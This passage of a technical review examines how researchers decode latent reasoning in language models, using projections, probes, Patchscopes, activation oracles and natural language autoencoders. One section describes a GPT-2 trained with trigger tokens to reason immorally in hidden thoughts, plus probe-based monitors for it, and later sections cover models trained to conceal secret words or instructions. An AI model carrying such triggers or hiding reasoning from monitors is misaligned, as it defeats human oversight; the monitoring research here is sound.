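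*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) uses a more direct method. It takes the inner product of each latent thought with each node of the graph, without adding a closing marker or running further layers. Over three training runs of Coconut on ProsQA, the first thought's inner product averaged 6.6 for nodes on the best path and −0.3 for nodes that can't be reached from the start. These inner products measure the latent thought itself, whereas a forced continuation also depends on everything the model does afterwards.

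The justification from training doesn't apply to every latent-reasoning model. Coconut's arithmetic curriculum replaces each written step with two latent thoughts, so the model never learns to write after one or three. CODI's student learns to write only the answer, and only after all six thoughts. Forcing it to continue after two would still produce words, but it was never trained on what to write at that point.

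### The probability of a whole name

Because an invented name can take several tokens, Hao and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in it. For a candidate $c$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the candidate probability after $k$ thoughts is

$$P_k(c) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p\,(t_j \mid x,\, h_1, \dots, h_k,\, s,\, t_{<j})$$

where $x$ is the question and $s$ stands for the closing marker and any words before the name, such as "Every".

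Suppose Tom is a terpus, a fompus and also a "tergus", and that each name has two tokens. The probabilities here are invented:

| Candidate | First token | Second token, given the first | Candidate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| terpus | "ter", 0.60 | "pus", 0.50 | 0.30 |
| tergus | "ter", 0.60 | "gus", 0.45 | 0.27 |
| fompus | "fom", 0.38 | "pus", 0.95 | 0.36 |

The most probable name is fompus, but greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, would start with "ter" and write "terpus". A researcher who looked only at first tokens would make the same mistake, and could not tell terpus from tergus because both start with "ter". The probabilities of the three candidates add up to 0.93 because the model assigns the remaining 0.07 to other text.

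### From lempus to rorpus

Hao and colleagues' main example is a test puzzle about Alex, who is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. After one latent thought, lempus has the highest probability of these four candidates, but at 0.33 it is at most narrowly preferred, since an even split would give each 0.25. After two thoughts, the candidates are Alex's grandchildren in the graph, and rorpus has a probability of 0.87. Rorpus is a child of grimpus, and Hao and colleagues contrast this choice with following lempus.

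The written continuations also improved. After one latent thought, Coconut wrote a path that ended at an irrelevant node, but after two it solved the puzzle. A GPT-2 trained on ordinary chain of thought reached a dead end, then invented an arrow, "Every yumpus is a rempus", and continued.

Hao and colleagues infer that Coconut isn't doing greedy search, which would commit to lempus and consider only its children. The numbers support them on this. Suppose the model had simply carried its first distribution one step along the arrows. The probability of a grandchild $c$ would then be

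$$P_2(c) = \sum_a P_1(a)\,T(c \mid a)$$

where $a$ runs over Alex's four categories and $T(c \mid a)$ is the probability of stepping from $a$ to $c$. If grimpus is the only parent of rorpus, this sum is at most 0.33, because no category had more than lempus. Even if sterpus and zhorpus also lead to rorpus, it can't exceed 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. The observed 0.87 is higher than either limit, so the model must have changed its preferences between the two readings.

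They also infer, more broadly, that the pattern resembles breadth-first search, a procedure that examines every node one step from the start before moving on to nodes two steps away. The example is compatible with that and with other methods. A model that traced arrows back from the two categories in the question might barely distinguish Alex's four categories at first, then find rorpus easily because it is closer to the target. Or the model might do most of its reasoning after the closing marker, and do it better when the step it has to write is nearer the end. To establish that the model performs a breadth-first search, we would need evidence that it keeps several candidates available in its latent thoughts and uses them, not only that its written preferences changed.

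### More thoughts, better answers

Hao and colleagues present this search as a fundamental mechanism behind Coconut's improvement with larger $k$. They ran the same weights on the ProsQA test set with zero to six thoughts, and accuracy rose with the number of thoughts. They also classified the written paths. A "correct path" is one of the shortest routes to the right answer, a "wrong target" path is valid but ends at the wrong node, and a "hallucination" has a break or includes an arrow that isn't in the graph. Hallucinations and wrong targets became less common with more thoughts.

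Part of that decline follows from how paths are classified. When the model writes only the end of a path, Hao and colleagues count it as correct if some valid beginning would complete it. In the puzzle about Tom, "Every brimpus is a lempus" would count as correct after two thoughts whether or not the model had considered terpus. A model that writes fewer steps also has fewer chances to invent an arrow, and one that writes only the answer has none. The rise in answer accuracy doesn't depend on how paths are classified.

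The finished model may have partly lost the ability to continue in words after only one or two thoughts. Hao and colleagues train for five epochs (passes through the training puzzles) per stage, then stay in the last stage until epoch 50. In the retraining that *The Illusion of Superposition?* describes, stage 1 covers epochs 5 to 9 and stage 6 begins at epoch 30, so any final-stage checkpoint comes at least 20 epochs after the model was last trained to continue after one thought. A low score at $k = 1$ could therefore reflect forgetting as well as an unfinished search.

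A simple remedy is to mix earlier stages into the training schedule. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *worries about latent reasoning in llms*, describes this as an optional part of Coconut that keeps the model able to write a chain of thought from any step. In the current version of Hao and colleagues' paper, the set-up for the search analysis lists the epochs per stage but doesn't mention mixing. Mixing makes the comparison between values of $k$ much fairer, because the model has recent practice at all of them.

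Results from models without latent thoughts also weaken the link between search and accuracy. Coconut answered 97.0% of ProsQA puzzles correctly, compared with 77.5% for GPT-2 trained on written reasoning. But when Hao and colleagues kept the curriculum and replaced the latent thoughts with identical filler tokens, accuracy was 96.6%. When they put nothing in place of the removed steps, it was 95.5%. Neither variant feeds a hidden state back, so almost all of the improvement is possible without latent thoughts. These models may still search several paths at once within their layers, but we can't conclude from the accuracy figures that Coconut does such a search in its latent thoughts.

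### How the probability spreads over candidates

To check whether the Alex puzzle was typical, Hao and colleagues measured how concentrated the candidate probabilities were in each puzzle in the test set. For each one, they recorded the probability of the top candidate and the combined probabilities of the top two and the top three. In the invented example with tergus, these would be 0.36, 0.66 and 0.93. They plotted each of these three values against its percentile among all the puzzles.

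If the model nearly always put all its probability on one candidate, the three curves would lie on top of each other. A gap between the lower two means that the runner-up also has substantial probability. The puzzles are sorted separately for each curve, so the gap at the 50th percentile doesn't describe any particular puzzle. However, the area between the lower two curves equals the runner-up's average probability.

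The gaps were noticeable after the first thought and narrower after the second. Hao and colleagues interpret this as the model moving from parallel exploration to a more focused search. The plots show that the model was uncertain in more cases than the Alex example. They don't show whether one latent thought holds all those candidates at once, because the spread appears only in what the model would write afterwards.

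A spread-out distribution can also come from a model that has finished searching. The average ProsQA puzzle has 1.6 shortest paths, but the training data gives only one written solution per puzzle. Suppose two shortest paths start with different categories, and nothing in the puzzle indicates which one the written solution follows. Giving each category a probability of 0.5 then minimizes expected loss, even if the model has already computed where both lead. A model that can't distinguish a good category from a dead end would also give each 0.5. Separating these cases would require testing puzzles with a single correct first step, where a model that had already solved the puzzle would minimize its loss by putting all the probability on that step.

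The narrowing is similarly ambiguous, because after two thoughts the candidates are often only one or two arrows from the answer, and almost any method of solving the puzzle should leave less uncertainty by then.

### Height and the value claim

The second claim is that the candidate probabilities estimate each node's potential to lead to the correct answer. In the caption to the Alex example, Hao and colleagues say that the probability "can be interpreted as an implicit value function", and in the main text they define it as one. The evidence has to come from how well the probabilities distinguish nodes that lead to the target from nodes that don't, because a definition can't establish that they behave like values.

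Hao and colleagues test this using a node's height, which is its distance from a leaf (a node with no outgoing arrows). They expected nodes near the start of a puzzle to be harder to evaluate because more of the graph lies beyond them. Across the test set, the model tended to give correct nodes high probabilities and incorrect nodes low ones when height was low. The two groups were harder to tell apart at greater heights. Hao and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning helps by delaying a decision until the model reaches nodes it can judge accurately.

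The paper defines height in two ways, however. The caption to the Alex example uses the longest distance to any leaf, and the text that introduces the height analysis uses the shortest. The difference can be large. In the appendix's fuller puzzle about Tom, which has 23 arrows, terpus leads straight to lorpus, a leaf, so its shortest distance is 1. But terpus also leads to gerpus, then brimpus, then lempus, so its longest distance is 3. The explanation that height reflects how much of the graph remains to be explored fits the longest distance better, because a node with many descendants can still have a shortest distance of 1.

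The model could also produce this result without estimating value. In the fuller puzzle, Tom is a terpus and a dumpus, and dumpus is a leaf. After one thought the model has to write a sentence beginning "Every", but the puzzle has no sentence beginning "Every dumpus". A model that had only learned to repeat sentences from the question would therefore give dumpus a low probability and appear to have evaluated it correctly. Height also tends to fall along a path, so the model more often reaches low nodes after an extra thought. Comparing nodes of different heights after the same number of thoughts would remove this second problem.

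The next step in the fuller puzzle shows how the training target can conflict with reading the probabilities as values. From terpus, both brimpus and gerpus can lead to lempus, so both count as correct nodes. The written solution takes the shorter route through brimpus, so training pushes the probability of brimpus up and that of gerpus down. By longest distance, gerpus has a height of 2 and brimpus a height of 1. Detours like this would make the model appear less certain about higher nodes, even if it could correctly determine that both routes reach the answer.

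## Training a probe to detect one chosen quantity

Vocabulary projection and forced continuation both return words, but a latent thought might also store things that have no word, such as the number of arrows left before lempus. A researcher can look for such a quantity by collecting hidden states from many problems, labeling each one with the quantity's true value, and fitting a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. A linear probe only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant.

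### Directions that match no word

For a quantity with several possible values, a linear probe gives value $c$ the probability

$$p(c \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)_c$$

where $A$ has one row for each value. This is almost the formula for vocabulary projection, softmax($Wh$), but the researcher fits $A$ and $b$ to the labels and leaves the language model, including $W$, unchanged. For a yes-or-no quantity a single row $w$ is enough, and the probability of "yes" is $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

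Suppose the toy hidden states had a third number that no word's row uses, so that the rows of $W$ were (1, 0, 0) for "terpus", (0, 1, 0) for "fompus" and (−1, 0, 0) for "Tom". The states (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 2) would then give identical word probabilities. If the third number were the distance to lempus, projection would not show it, but a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) would return 3 and 2.

A real output matrix has tens of thousands of rows acting on only 768 numbers, so few directions leave every word's score unchanged. But a stored quantity may shift the scores of many unrelated words slightly without bringing a recognisably related word into the top ten. Researchers can train a probe on any label they can compute, including whether the model's final answer will be correct, which matters for the claim that token probabilities can be read as a value function.

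### What high accuracy leaves open

A probe learns from its labels, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. To measure this problem, they trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to name each word's part of speech from a list of 45. They also built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the same list and keeps it wherever it occurs. Because these labels have nothing to do with language, a probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control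 task.

| Probe | Part of speech, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task are therefore very weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal. Accuracy can also mislead in comparisons between layers. Probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second, perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first. Similarly, higher accuracy on one latent thought than on another need not mean that it contains more of the reasoning.

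Memorization can also inflate accuracy when the test problems overlap with the training problems. Hidden states from one solution resemble each other, so splitting states at random puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four. Arithmetic needs a stricter separation, because two questions can both contain 2 + 3, and a probe could memorize the answer 5. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, kept every sum in their test set out of the training set.

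Even on new problems, a probe may find something in a latent thought that the model had already worked out while reading the question. A baseline probe on the question's hidden states can reveal this. Kudo and colleagues made this comparison for written reasoning, using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and a separate linear probe for each position, layer and variable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the question found A in 17.9% of test problems, and the best probe on the written steps found it in 97.4%. For B, which takes one addition, the figures were 50.5% and 100%. If a probe on a latent thought found B with 60% accuracy, it would be well above the 10% expected from guessing a digit, but most of that accuracy would also be available from the question.

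On other tasks, the model's answer can be read before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts. Their probe was a single direction, the average state for questions the model went on to answer "yes" minus the average for those it answered "no". They scored 500 new questions per task by how closely each state pointed in that direction. The table lists AUC, the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5.

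| Task | AUC, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Is the behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. This fits Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic results and suggests that an early answer is most likely when the model doesn't need the written steps. The probe may also detect something broader than an answer. When Cox and colleagues projected the anachronism direction onto the vocabulary, the top words expressed general concepts such as "impossible".

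Larger models can show the same effect. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that probes combining several positions identified DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions significantly more often than chance (28%) while the model was still reading the question. Finding the answer in a first latent thought is therefore weak evidence that latent reasoning produced it, unless the same probe fails to find the answer when applied to the question.

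Near the end of the reasoning, a probe may instead pick up the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic puzzles in which the written reasoning names several candidates. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, their probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The two accuracies ranked the other way for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice knowledge questions, with a different kind of probe, so this isn't a general rule. The problem is less likely with latent thoughts because most of them come several positions before any word, but probes at the closing marker or the answer position face the full risk.

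### Following a running total through CODI

A chain of calculations with known intermediate results gives a probe clear targets. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained CODI on such chains, using a GPT-2-style transformer with only three layers and hidden states of 256 numbers. The model reads whole numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ between 1 and 49 and has to update a running state:

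$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 7, 9 and 3, the first step gives 7×9 + 1 = 64, so $s_2$ = 14, and the second gives 14×3 + 1 = 43, which is the answer. The teacher learns to write out each state, and the student has the usual six latent thoughts.

Liang and Pan fitted a separate linear probe for each target, position and layer, with one row for each of the 50 possible values and no constant term. They used about 5,000 test problems for each chain length and kept only those the model answered correctly. They reported accuracy on a held-out fifth, where guessing would be right 2% of the time.

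On two-step problems, a probe could decode $s_2$ from all six latent thoughts with accuracy approaching 100%. Vocabulary projection also recovered it, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 depending on the thought. However, the probe could already decode $s_2$ at the marker that opens latent mode, after the second of the three layers. The model had therefore computed $s_2$ before it passed on its first latent thought, and the latent thoughts only carried the result. Without the probe at the marker as a baseline, it would look as if the model had calculated $s_2$ in its latent thoughts.

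The probe could have memorized some of its answers. There are only 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so with thousands of problems split at random, many pairs in the test set probably also appear in the training set. But projection, which has no training set to memorize, also finds $s_2$.

The model seems to combine $s_2$ with the last input, $x_3$, only at the answer marker. Probes could not decode $x_3$ from the latent thoughts, but they decoded it almost perfectly at the closing marker and about 85% of the time at the answer marker, where several attention heads attend directly to $x_3$ in the question. To see how $s_2$ reaches the answer marker, Liang and Pan blocked attention from that marker to the opening marker, all six thoughts and the closing marker. On problems the model had solved, this cut accuracy from 100% to 3.8%. Unblocking just the second thought raised accuracy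 to 97%, while unblocking just the sixth raised it to 28%, even though a probe can decode $s_2$ from both. Activation patching, which tests whether the model uses a stored result, also showed that $s_2$ mattered at the opening marker and in the early thoughts.

The latent thoughts come closest to step-by-step calculation on three-step problems. Under vocabulary projection, $s_2$ appears early in the latent thoughts and $s_3$ is clearest near the closing marker, while $x_4$ goes directly to the answer marker. (The appendix's text numbers these states one lower than its figure caption does, but the patching results fit the caption.) Liang and Pan found this sequence with most of the random seeds and small architectures they tried, but in some runs only $s_3$ became readable.

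On longer chains the sequence mostly disappears:

| Steps | States readable in the latent thoughts |
|---|---|
| 2 | $s_2$ throughout |
| 3 | $s_2$ early, $s_3$ near the end |
| 4 to 31 | usually only the last state before the answer, sometimes the last two |

In a five-step example, $s_4$ was readable in the early thoughts and $s_5$ towards the end, with no sign of $s_2$ or $s_3$. With 31 steps, using anywhere from 1 to 20 latent thoughts, or up to seven layers, left the pattern much the same.

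Liang and Pan attribute this to how much the answer depends on earlier states. Multiplying by 10 and adding 1, modulo 50, turns both 3 and 8 into 31, so later states can't depend on which of the two came before. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge states in this way, so in a long chain the early states usually have little effect on the answer. With a prime modulus, no input merges states. When the modulus was 41, the last intermediate state could no longer be read, and CODI answered 8.7% of problems correctly, compared with 44.0% for modulus 50. A model trained to write out the states scored 100% on both.

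They found the same contrast without arithmetic, by building chains from a fixed set of eight functions on 50 states. When every function kept all states distinct, the late state became unreadable on long chains. When some functions merged states, every intermediate state was readable in CODI on chains of up to four steps, one more than with the polynomials. So the latent calculation does not become unreadable at a fixed number of steps.

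These probes were trained to detect only exact states. If a later input will merge 3 with 8, the model could store just the remainder after division by 5, which is 3 for both. A probe for the exact state would then do poorly even though the model had kept all the necessary information. A probe for the remainder would test this possibility. Because the probes were restricted to correct runs, they also can't show whether failures come from losing the running state or from something later. This limitation matters more on long chains, where the model often fails.

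The training objective also affects what a probe can find. On 31-step chains, the late state remained readable when Liang and Pan removed the loss that aligns the student with the teacher, but not when they also removed the teacher's own task. This model therefore seems to represent the states because it learns to write them. A probe could also read the complete sequence of states from a plain three-layer transformer with no latent thoughts, with each state readable at the position of the next input in the question, but it could read almost none of the sequence from a five-layer version.

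### A detector for misaligned reasoning

Probes might also help monitor models for harmful reasoning that never appears in words. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested this on a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut's curriculum. The training data came from 12,000 short social scenarios. In one, Jack never repaid a friend's $10,000 loan, and can either give the friend $12,000 or claim to have donated the money to charity. For each scenario, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning.

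Nobody can label a latent thought as immoral by reading it, so Ramjee used two artificial trigger tokens at the start of the prompt. An "arming" trigger was paired with immoral reasoning, and a "release" trigger permitted an immoral action if the arming trigger was also present. The last column gives the results for 1,000 test scenarios with six latent thoughts, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in testing, % |
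|---|---|---|---|
| None | moral | moral | 94.2 |
| Arming | immoral | moral | 91.7 |
| Release | moral | moral | 93.8 |
| Both | immoral | immoral | 12.4 |

Ramjee defines a run as armed if adding the release trigger would make the action immoral. The probe's labels record only whether the arming trigger is present. These labels mostly match the definition, but about one in eight runs with both triggers still ended in a moral action, so some runs labelled as armed probably don't meet it.

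Ramjee trained a separate logistic regression detector for each latent thought to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. The model's actions differ between these two cases. Ramjee then applied each detector, without retraining, to new scenarios with either the arming trigger alone or no trigger. The actions in both of these cases are almost always moral, so a detector that had only learned to predict the action should fail to tell them apart.

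| Accuracy, % | Thought 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair | 97.2 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| New pair, main results | 89.4 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| New pair, from the appendix's counts | 89.7 | 87.4 | 84.2 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 74.0 |

The last two rows describe the same test and should match. They do match on the first thought and on the direction of the decline, but the sixth thought is barely better than guessing in one row and still fairly informative in the other.

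Ramjee interprets the decline as a sign that the model starts to reason immorally, then corrects itself before acting. The decline may instead come from the curriculum. By the last stage, the model learns to write only the action, which is moral both with the arming trigger alone and with no trigger, so training puts little pressure on the later thoughts to differ between the two cases. Forcing the model to write out its remaining steps after two thoughts could help decide between these explanations, since those steps would be either moral or immoral. The model should still be able to write them because Ramjee mixed earlier stages into the training.

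Even the detector for the first thought would raise many false alarms if used as a monitor. It flagged 887 of 1,000 armed runs and 94 of 1,000 runs without a trigger. If one run in a hundred were armed, only about 9% of the detector's warnings would be correct.

A more basic concern is that the detector may have learned only whether the prompt contained the arming trigger. Ramjee chose the training pair so that the detector couldn't rely on the release trigger, which appears in both positive and negative examples. But the arming trigger appears in every positive example and no negative one, in both training and testing, and each latent thought can draw on the prompt through attention. The new pair changes the scenarios and actions but not this cue.

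One result counts against the simplest version of this objection, because it shows that a trigger token doesn't automatically change the latent thoughts much. With the release trigger alone, their average cosine similarity to the latent thoughts without a trigger was at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction. The arming trigger changed them more, with a similarity of 0.9952 at the first thought. But the model needs to remember the arming trigger, because at earlier stages that trigger determines which reasoning the model writes. Stored information that the trigger was present would be enough for the detector, whether or not the model goes on to consider deceiving anyone in its latent thoughts.

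The baseline probe on the prompt's last hidden state, before latent mode begins, would help here too. If it separated the two conditions equally well, the latent thoughts would add nothing to the detection. A harder test would use a model that had learned to reason immorally in some scenarios without a trigger token, so the detector could not rely on one.

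## Decoders that describe a hidden state in sentences

The decoders described so far return a word, a name or the value of a quantity that the researcher chose in advance. A latent thought in the puzzle about Tom could fit none of these forms, such as "terpus leads to lempus, and fompus leads nowhere useful". A decoder that writes sentences could report this relation without anyone having to look for it. However, language models write fluent sentences whatever input they receive, so the decoder's output needs more checking than a word list does.

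### Copying a hidden state into another prompt

The simplest decoder of this kind needs no training, because it uses the model itself to describe a hidden state. *Patchscopes* (2024) sets out the general method, in which a researcher takes a hidden state from one prompt, writes it over a hidden state in a second prompt, and lets the model complete the second prompt. The researcher chooses the prompt, position, model and layer for both the source and the target, and several older methods are special cases. For example, vocabulary projection is equivalent to copying the state into the last layer, where only the output matrix remains to be applied.

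Consider the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete it, a model has to get from the description to a spider and from the spider to 8, but the text never names the spider. A researcher could look for this middle entity as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence and save the hidden state at "webs" after a middle layer.
2. Run the model on a second prompt that doesn't mention spiders or webs, such as "cat means cat; Tuesday means Tuesday; x means".
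3. When this run reaches the chosen layer, replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue. If it writes "spider", the saved state contained enough information to identify the animal.

This avoids one problem with forced continuation, where later positions can attend to the question. The second prompt doesn't include the question, so any information about webs must come from the copied state. But that state still passes through more layers before the model writes a word. If it contained only "an animal that spins webs", those layers could derive "spider" even if the model had not yet done so in the original run. The completion therefore shows that the state contains enough information to identify a spider, but not that the model had already taken the first of the two steps.

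### Training a model to answer questions about a hidden state

Patchscopes relies on the model happening to make sense of a hidden state in an unfamiliar place. In 2024 Pan and colleagues proposed training a model for this, a task they called LatentQA. Their data, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues describe it in *Activation Oracles* (2025), consists of synthetic conversations in which a system prompt (a set of instructions that precedes the conversation) gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The decoder receives hidden states from the conversation and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Because the researchers know the system prompt, they also know the right answer. As usual in supervised training, the loss is the negative log-probability of that answer:

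$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_m \log p\,(a_m \mid v_1, \dots, v_K,\, q,\, a_{<m})$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are the saved hidden states, $q$ is the question and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the answer. This loss rewards a correct answer whether the decoder found it in the hidden states or guessed it from the question.

Researchers had tested earlier decoders only on tasks close to their training. Karvonen and colleagues trained more general ones, which they call activation oracles, on about a million examples. They kept Pan's questions, turned seven classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, and added a task that needs no labels: given up to 20 consecutive hidden states, write up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them. Each oracle started with the weights of the model it would read, which was Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Haiku 3.5. In the three open models,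 a saved vector $v$ enters the oracle after its second layer, at a placeholder token whose own hidden state is $h$:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The rescaling lets one oracle accept vectors from different layers. It also discards the length of $v$, so the oracle can't report anything that a model stores only in that length.

For one test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On versions of Llama 3.3 70B that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Both oracle scores come from giving it every hidden state in the prompt. For the secret words, giving it a single state worked better.

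### Turning a hidden state into text and back

An activation oracle needs questions with known answers, which limits what it can learn to report. A natural language autoencoder needs neither. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models. The verbalizer $V$ receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few hundred words at most. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and has to recover the hidden state. Training minimizes the average squared error:

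$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\,\|h - R(z)\|^2\,\big]$$

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average hidden state.

Training starts with Claude Opus 4.5 reading snippets of text and listing the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the hidden state at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to recover the hidden state from the list. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance. The two models then train together without the lists, and reinforcement learning favors descriptions that let the reconstructor get closest to the original state. The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained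 60% to 80% of the variance.

On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, although some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The results are therefore useful for comparing autoencoders, but they don't show that the descriptions contain anything a reader of the text would miss.

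A stronger test is to edit the description. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the autoencoder's description of Opus 4.6's hidden state suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, also changed related words such as "carrot", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's hidden state. This worked as intended about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The description therefore captured something that influences the model's rhyme. Replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes.

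### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

The training loss doesn't require descriptions to be true. Suppose a model has only two hidden states, (2, 1) and (0, 1), which occur equally often. Their average is (1, 1), and always guessing it gives a squared error of 1. The verbalizer writes "a recipe for bread" for the first state and "a list of kings" for the second, and the reconstructor turns these into (1.8, 1) and (0.4, 1). The average squared error is (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.1, so the autoencoder explains 90% of the variance. It would score the same if the verbalizer swapped the two phrases and the reconstructor had been trained on the swapped phrases.

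*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the description replaces the compressed code of an ordinary autoencoder. A code only has to tell one state from another, so a description may identify a state without explaining it. Early evidence of this comes from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

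*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, tested whether training corrects an autoencoder that starts with false descriptions, as it should if true descriptions make reconstruction easier. Some autoencoders started with implausible descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. Reinforcement learning raised their share of plausible descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In autoencoders that started with plausible descriptions, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%. The post presents these results as a reason to doubt the method if they also hold at larger scale. In the much larger Claude models, the descriptions did improve on tests with known answers, but the starting point mattered there too. In early experiments without Opus 4.5's lists, some autoencoders wrote garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

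Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mostly on what the words mean, not their exact form. This makes a code based on wording unlikely, but it doesn't rule out descriptions that consistently stand for something other than what they say. For example, if "a list of kings" stood for the bread recipe, its French translation would too.

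### Checking where the words come from

Even a true description may not describe the model's reasoning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes between the text the model read, the model's processing and the decoder's processing. It argues that some published explanations draw on the decoder's processing rather than the model's.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one way this can happen, called text inversion. The decoder reconstructs the surrounding text from the hidden state, then answers the question from that text. In the puzzle about Tom, a decoder might recover the puzzle from the first latent thought, solve it and write "terpus leads to lempus", even if GPT-2 had not worked this out. Activation oracles are directly trained to reconstruct text, because one of their training tasks is to write the tokens that came before a hidden state.

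Secret words are a good control because they don't appear in the prompt. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B also started from the original model, which had no secret word, so it couldn't have learned "gold" or "moon" as the secret from its own training. A correct answer must have come from the hidden states or from a lucky guess.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used a related control. It ran the original model and a version with a secret word on the same input and gave the verbalizer the difference between their hidden states. Subtracting should cancel most of what the two states have in common, including information about the prompt. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most versions. Extra training on such differences improved the results, even for versions left out of that training.

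Researchers can also compare what a decoder reports with what a model says after reading the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this by asking Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen3-8B answered from either the text or descriptions of four to eight hidden states chosen at random from the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. Descriptions that only reconstructed the text would not have given it this advantage, since it could already read the text in full. But the verbalizer that wrote the descriptions may have inferred the age or language itself, because its training rewards noticing such things.

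A researcher can check whether a decoder is biased toward certain answers by changing the hidden state and keeping everything else the same. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that ranks a fixed list of candidates, each of which can be several tokens long. If swapping in a different hidden state doesn't change the ranking, the ranking reflects the candidates' names and not the state. This ranking method would suit the invented names in ProsQA.

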